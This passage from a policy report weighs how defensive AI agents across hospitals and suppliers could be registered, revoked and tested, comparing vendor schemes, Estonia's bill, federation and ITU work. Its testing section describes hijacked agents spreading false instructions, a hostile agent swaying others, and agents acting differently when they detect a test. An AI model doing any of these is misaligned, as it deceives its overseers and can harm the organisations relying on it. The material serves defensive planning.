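A members' scheme can run out of money. In 2025 the US government ended its funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, and the centre moved to paid membership. An agreement governing agents should specify who takes over the membership list and the keys if the operator closes.

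### Vendors and company-run access schemes

A security vendor that already runs agents for many hospitals can start running shared rules sooner than any committee. It can give all its customers the same message format and cut off a compromised agent everywhere within minutes. But customers have little influence over the terms, and the vendor may struggle to be impartial when its own product caused the incident.

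OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are existing schemes in which a company sets the terms. They use identity verification, monitoring and revocation to control who may use advanced AI capabilities, according to Biometric Update. Admission covers only the use of a model, and each company has its own criteria for admitting and suspending users, so a hospital that one accepts may not qualify with the other.

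An organisation that depends on one company's models can lose access to them even if it has broken no rule. In June 2026, after a reported safeguard bypass, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Biometric Update. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A hospital whose defensive agent ran on one of them would have had to switch models or do without the agent.

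Other vendors are still developing their schemes. Entrust, a digital security company, has launched a programme in which selected customers and technology partners will develop controls for agents that work across organisations, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*. The participants still have to identify practical uses and validate the designs.

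Problems can also arise between two well-run vendor platforms when one doesn't warn the other about a faulty tool. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a telecoms network in which one vendor's agent relies on a tool from another vendor. The second vendor notices the tool gives bad advice and restricts it within its own systems. The first vendor's agent receives no notice of the restriction and keeps following the advice.

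Sharma and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson propose sending every affected vendor a standard notice of such a restriction. A restricted tool would also have to pass through a monitored stage before it was fully trusted again. In their simulations, the notices cut how long the fault could spread unnoticed from hours to near real time. They did not test real networks or defensive agents, but a hospital would face the same problem if its supplier's vendor had quietly restricted the supplier's agent.

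### Estonia's plan to register agents

Estonia has the most concrete plan for a state register. Under the plan, as the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described it in June, agents would act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. An agent might be allowed only to view data, for example, or to draw up payments below a certain amount.

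The resulting bill is much narrower. A person could register an additional "agent code" in a central database, where others could check whom an agent acts for, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. For now, only private individuals could register an agent, and only one each, so a hospital could not register its defensive agent. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that the agent would not receive its own personal identification code and that the person would remain responsible for its actions.

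Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the country's bill on registering AI agents dangerous in its current form. The company's main technical objection is that a code in a register is of little use unless the agent can also authenticate itself as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card. According to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, Estonia's IT industry association objected that the bill left liability unclear when an agent submits a user's data to the authorities. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved it anyway on 12 November. Parliament must still approve it before it becomes law.

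### Open standards, China and the ITU

Open standards let agents from any vendor use the same formats and checks without a central operator. Standards for portable, signed credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by automatically issuing free certificates to websites. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. Without a central provider, there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

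China has a national standard for connecting agents. A common standard can make products from different developers compatible, but it doesn't determine whether a particular supplier should obey a particular hospital. Hospitals and suppliers in other countries would benefit only if their vendors supported the same standard or built a reliable way to translate to and from it.

International work is at an earlier stage. In July, the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. According to Biometric Update, 54 governments backed it. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO in Paris, according to Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026*. It scheduled the next for January in Geneva.

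The ITU's terms of reference limit the group to preparing for later standards. It will study how organisations establish, check and revoke trust in agents, including across borders. It will not cover agent protocols, AI governance or the content of national digital IDs. The Next Web (2026) expects technical recommendations rather than binding rules, and notes that companies may establish their own conventions before the group finishes.

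| Initiative | Status in December 2026 | Use to the hospital and its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sector sharing centres | Working | Warnings and a model for membership rules |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's access schemes | Working | Access to advanced models |
| Entrust's programme | Launched, with controls still in development | Possible future products |
| Estonia's agent codes | Bill with cabinet approval | None while organisations are excluded |
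| China's standard | National standard | Compatibility, if both organisations' vendors support it |
| ITU focus group | Preparatory work | Possible basis for later standards |

### One register or many?

The best argument for central registration is that everyone can check and revoke agents in one place. If an attacker takes over the hospital's agent, the hospital sends one notice instead of contacting 50 suppliers, any of which might react late. A small clinic can look up an unfamiliar agent without having to judge its certificates.

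A register that ties every agent to a verified owner also makes it harder to fake independent confirmation. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. If 20 agents warn the supplier about its server, the supplier needs to know whether they belong to 20 hospitals or to one attacker.

Estonia's identity cards illustrate a strength and a weakness of centralisation. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 cards. The government could suspend the affected certificates centrally, but the flaw had put most of the country's cardholders at risk at once. A register of agents would also be incomplete whoever ran it, because attackers have no reason to register their own agents honestly.

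Federation is meant to prevent a single failure from stopping everyone's defences and to keep any single body from watching everyone. If the supplier queried a central register each time it received a request, the register's records would show which hospitals were contacting which suppliers during an attack. The attacker would want that information, and a government might too.

Federation provides this protection only if each member can vouch for its own agents and nobody else's. Website security lacked that limit in 2011, when an intruder took over the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for sites such as Google's. Browsers accepted them because they trusted DigiNotar, like many other certificate authorities, to vouch for any website. A break-in at one authority therefore endangered users of them all.

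For defensive agents, keeping a small central list and letting members otherwise deal with each other directly seems better than a fully central system or one with no centre. Estonia's X-Road, which connects public and private databases, has a similar structure. A central operator maintains the list of members, and data passes directly between them. A hospital group could keep a central list of members and revoked agents, and send every member a signed copy at short intervals. Each hospital would issue credentials to its own agents and send its evidence straight to the supplier. If the list became unavailable, members could rely on their last copy for, say, an hour, and after that accept only warnings.

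An attacker who controlled the operator could still add a false member or remove a genuine one. Requiring an existing member to co-sign each change would make this harder. Urgent revocations might then take longer, unless members allowed the operator to suspend an agent, but not admit one, without a co-signature.

### Lock-in, borders and cost

A hospital is locked in if it cannot change vendors without rebuilding its connections to its partners. A vendor-run scheme carries the greatest risk of lock-in, because the vendor may hold the agent's identity, permissions and logs. Open standards reduce the risk but do not remove it. Reid and colleagues warn that major vendors may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making their identity systems work together. A state register could lock in a whole country if it supported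 only one technical system. The members' agreement should therefore require vendors to export permissions and logs in a common format, and joint tests should include agents from at least two vendors.

National registers are weakest across borders. An Estonian code would help a German supplier only if the supplier could check it and German rules gave it some effect. According to Biometric Update, digital credentials for people still work poorly across borders. A members' agreement can bind a German supplier and an Estonian hospital without a treaty, although each must still obey its own country's law. Federation therefore works better across borders, at least until governments recognise one another's registers.

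Central registration costs organisations less than a members' scheme if the state pays for it. Members' fees have to cover staff, software and tests, and a small clinic also has to pay someone to maintain the permissions. Suppose a scheme for 40 hospitals costs $400,000 a year. Equal shares would be $10,000 each, but if the ten largest hospitals paid $31,000 each, the other 30 would pay only $3,000 each. The large hospitals would probably want more control in return, so the agreement should separate voting rights from fees.

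Taking part in standards work also requires staff time, which is easy to overlook. The ITU says anyone from a member country can join the focus group free of charge, but a small hospital is unlikely to have an employee with time to attend. Its industry association could represent it. Public money would probably do the most good by funding a free credential issuer and a shared test environment, which small organisations need but cannot build alone. Reid and colleagues also suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise a common identity system for agents, though none had taken this on when they wrote in August.

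### Why members have to test together

The hospital can test its own agent thoroughly, but it cannot copy the supplier's agent into its laboratory to test the two together. The supplier can also change its agent without notice. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation without access to joint tests simulate a range of plausible partners, perhaps with copies of its own agent. This is better than no test, but copies may share the original's blind spots, and the results depend on the hospital's guesses about the supplier.

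A joint exercise replaces those guesses with the agents the members actually use. Organisations already hold such exercises for people. The US electricity industry's sharing centre, for example, runs one called GridEx every two years. For agents, the members would need a shared copy of their systems that contains no patient data and cannot reach the internet. The exercise could answer questions that no member can answer alone:

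- After the hospital revokes an agent, how many minutes pass before the last supplier refuses its requests?
- If a common threat feed wrongly lists the billing server, how many hospitals block it, and does anything stop them before the company loses all its clients?
- If the organisers secretly take over one member's agent, how far do its false instructions spread?
- Can investigators join the logs afterwards and identify who requested each action?

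The third question deserves particular attention because models tend to cooperate. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate among several others and lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The experiment did not involve cyber defence, but it gives members a reason to include a compromised agent in their tests as well as honest ones.

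Passing an exercise does not prove that the system is safe. If the agents complete 100 independent runs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would pass all 100 runs roughly one time in 20. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the exercise, and agents may behave differently when they detect a test. Results also become outdated as members change their models, so a yearly exercise is too infrequent on its own. Members could run a short automated test after every major update and the full exercise, with analysts and managers on the telephone, once or twice a year.

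Someone also has to decide who sees the results. Members may hide weaknesses if a poor result could lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor win a contract. The organisers could give each member its own detailed results and share only the faults that affect the whole group. They should still be able to keep an agent out of live use until its owner fixes any dangerous faults.
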